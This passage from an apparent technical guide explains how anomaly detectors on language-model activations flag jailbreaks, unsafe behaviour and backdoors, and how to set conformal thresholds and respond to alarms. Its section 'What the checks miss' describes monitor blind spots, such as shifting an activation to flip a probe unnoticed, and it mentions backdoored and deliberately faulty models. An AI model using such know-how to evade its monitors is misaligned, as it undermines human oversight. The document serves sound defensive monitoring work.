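The energy score flagged 99.8% of the texts with 80% typos and 2.3% of the clean texts, using a threshold two standard deviations above the clean-text average.

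The signal was weaker in a model trained on much more varied text. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding typos to 75% of the words in a set of exam questions raised the number of active latents by about 10%. A detector based on extra latents separated successful jailbreaks from unsuccessful ones with only 67.8% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Tests on larger models

Most tests of such detectors measure whether they can find harmful inputs or bad behaviour when fitted only on normal examples. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on six models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. On the five larger models, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91 and caught 41–64% of unsafe cases at a 5% false positive rate. Their best dictionary-based detector had a similar AUROC and caught 45–72%. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 91–96%.

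When Chen and colleagues added two collections of harmless text unlike the fitting data, the AUROC of their simpler dictionary detector fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. Adjusting the scores with labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data brought the AUROC back above 0.96 on every model.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined Mahalanobis distance with a safety classifier. The combination raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8% on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from the classifier's training data, at a 1% false positive rate on familiar conversations. But it also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, none of which the classifier alone had flagged.

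That result is terrible for a detector of harmful text but nearly ideal for a check on the operating envelope, because the training data contained no Swahili and nobody had shown that the classifier worked on it. An alarm from such a check should therefore mean that the classifier was never tested on this kind of text, not that the text is harmful.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defines normal text for the detector, and the share of Swahili conversations that it flagged fell to 7.6%. Someone using the detector to enforce a label should add such examples only after the probe has passed a test in Swahili. Otherwise, the examples would remove the warning without any evidence that the probe works in Swahili.

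Finding strange behaviour on ordinary-looking text is harder still. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many detectors on models fine-tuned to answer correctly for people with certain names and to use a faulty rule for others. One detector counted latents that had never been active on trusted examples. Some detectors did well on arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks.

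### From tokens to whole inputs

An alarm level that looks strict for single tokens can be far too loose for whole texts. Suppose 0.1% of normal tokens exceed it. If tokens are independent, the chance that a normal input of 1,000 tokens contains at least one alarm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To flag only 1% of such inputs, the level would have to be one that only about 1 in 100,000 normal tokens exceeds.

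Real tokens are not independent, because unusual ones tend to occur together. The average is still one flagged token per input, but if they come in groups of ten, only about 10% of inputs contain any. Since users rarely know how strongly tokens cluster, they should set the threshold on whole inputs:

1. Collect normal inputs like those the artifact will receive, such as 999 of them.
2. Compute the measure for every token, and keep only the highest value from each input.
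3. Sort these 999 values and use the tenth highest as the threshold.

A new normal input from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This holds regardless of how the tokens within an input depend on one another. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which describes a method for detecting signals hidden in generated text, applies the same idea to 512 groups of outputs. It sets the threshold at the highest score in any group, so a new group without a signal has at most a 1 in 513 chance of exceeding it.

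Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, turn the rank into a number that can support several thresholds at once:

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as a new input, the new input's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a user who wants alarms on only 0.1% of normal inputs needs at least 999 calibration inputs.

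The 1% false alarm rate in the example is an average over all the sets of inputs the user might have collected. With 999 inputs, about one set in twenty gives a threshold whose true rate is above 1.6%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows how to calculate an upper bound on this rate for every threshold.

Longer inputs can also raise the false alarm rate. If the calibration inputs have 1,000 tokens and users send 10,000, a 1% rate becomes 9.6%, assuming independent tokens. The user can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths. False alarms also add up across detectors, so four detectors need a rate of 0.25% each to guarantee a combined rate of at most 1%.

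None of these calculations holds if normal traffic changes. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a probe that predicts when a robot will fail, counting false alarms per task attempt instead of per step. On new tasks, the false alarm rate stayed within its target in only 40–86% of the experiments where they could certify a threshold.

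### What the checks miss

The detectors can miss feature drift. When a latent stops matching its explanation, reconstruction error can stay low and the number of active latents may not change.

A probe can also be wrong on an input with an ordinary Mahalanobis distance, because the distance combines all directions while a simple probe uses only one. Moving an activation five standard deviations along the probe's direction could reverse the probe's answer, but it adds only about 25 to the squared distance, d². For a Gemma 2 2B activation, d² ordinarily varies with a standard deviation of about 68, so the change would not stand out.

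Some unusual groups score as more normal than ordinary text on distance-based checks. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, measured how activations change from layer to layer in a small Qwen model and scored tweets by their distance from ordinary ones. Hateful tweets tended to score as less unusual than ordinary tweets, with an AUROC of 0.444. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same measurements, so they contained some useful information.

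The reason is that a group's average squared distance from the centre of normal text has two parts:

average squared distance = (distance of the group's own centre)² + spread around that centre

Suppose normal texts are centred at 0 with a variance of 9, so their average squared distance from the centre is 9. An unusual group centred at 1.5 with a variance of 1 has an average squared distance of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, so it is closer to the centre than normal texts are on average. Saghir found this pattern for hateful tweets and toxic chats, but not for spam or jailbreaks. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more generally that being far from the training data is different from being outside its distribution, and that larger models don't remove the difference.

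A detector may also be measuring something trivial, such as the length of the input. One score Saghir tested separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when the messages in the two groups were similar in length. A label can reasonably set a condition on length, but a program can check it by counting tokens, without looking at activations.

Regularly checking a random sample of real inputs can reveal false alarms on familiar text but rarely reveals missed attacks. If 100 of a million daily requests are harmful, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of containing one. The user can instead periodically send known attacks through the system and count how many the probe catches.

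### Responding to an alarm

An alarm means that the artifact's reading lacks support, so the user needs a rule for what to do without it:

| Response | Suitable when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the reading | A wrong reading would do more harm than none | Something else must decide the case |
| Report it as outside the tested range | An expert will interpret it | A hurried reader may ignore the warning |
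| Pass the case to another classifier | A decision is needed at once | The other classifier has its own limits |
| Revalidate | Many similar inputs trigger alarms | Labelling takes time |

A check can withhold the model's answer instead of a probe's reading. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) replace the answer with a fixed safe message when their detector finds an unusual change between layers. They set the threshold on 200 clean examples for a 10% false alarm rate, but the actual rate in their backdoor tests was 12–16%, so about one harmless request in seven would go unanswered. That rate may be acceptable for a model that could contain a backdoor, but it is high for an ordinary chat service.

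Showing a doubtful reading to a researcher exploring a dictionary does little harm if a warning appears next to it. For example, "Deception latent active; text longer than tested" is more useful than a blank. For steering vectors, the equivalent of withholding a reading is setting the coefficient to zero and returning the unsteered answer.

Passing a case to a second classifier works only if that classifier can handle it. Language models can also give too few distinct probabilities for a threshold to be set precisely. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing or spam, it used only 11 different values. A threshold meant to flag 1% of legitimate emails flagged 4%. Setting the threshold by rank reduced this to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5% because there was no value between the two thresholds.

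The response can also depend on how unusual an input is. Bista and colleagues clear an email if p is above 0.10, send it to an analyst if p is between 0.01 and 0.10, and block it only if p is 0.005 or below. Their p measures how suspicious an email is. A user who calculates p from how unfamiliar an input is could attach a warning to the reading below 0.10 and withhold it below 0.01, but shouldn't block a request just because it is unusual.

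A single alarm rarely justifies a new test. If a service receives 5,000 inputs a week and its detector is set to flag 1% of normal inputs, the user should expect about 50 alarms a week. If there are 200, the traffic has probably changed, and the user can label a sample of the flagged inputs and run the acceptance test on them. If the artifact passes, the user can extend the tested range and add these inputs to the detector's normal data. If it fails, the user can refit the artifact or stop using it on such inputs.

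After a model update, users need new thresholds as well as a new test, because the detectors use the same activations as the artifact. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the updated classifier, scoring a new set of legitimate inputs, and recalculating the ranks before deploying the classifier. The same order works for a refitted or realigned probe. The user can send the results to the artifact's maintainer, who can add them to the label.
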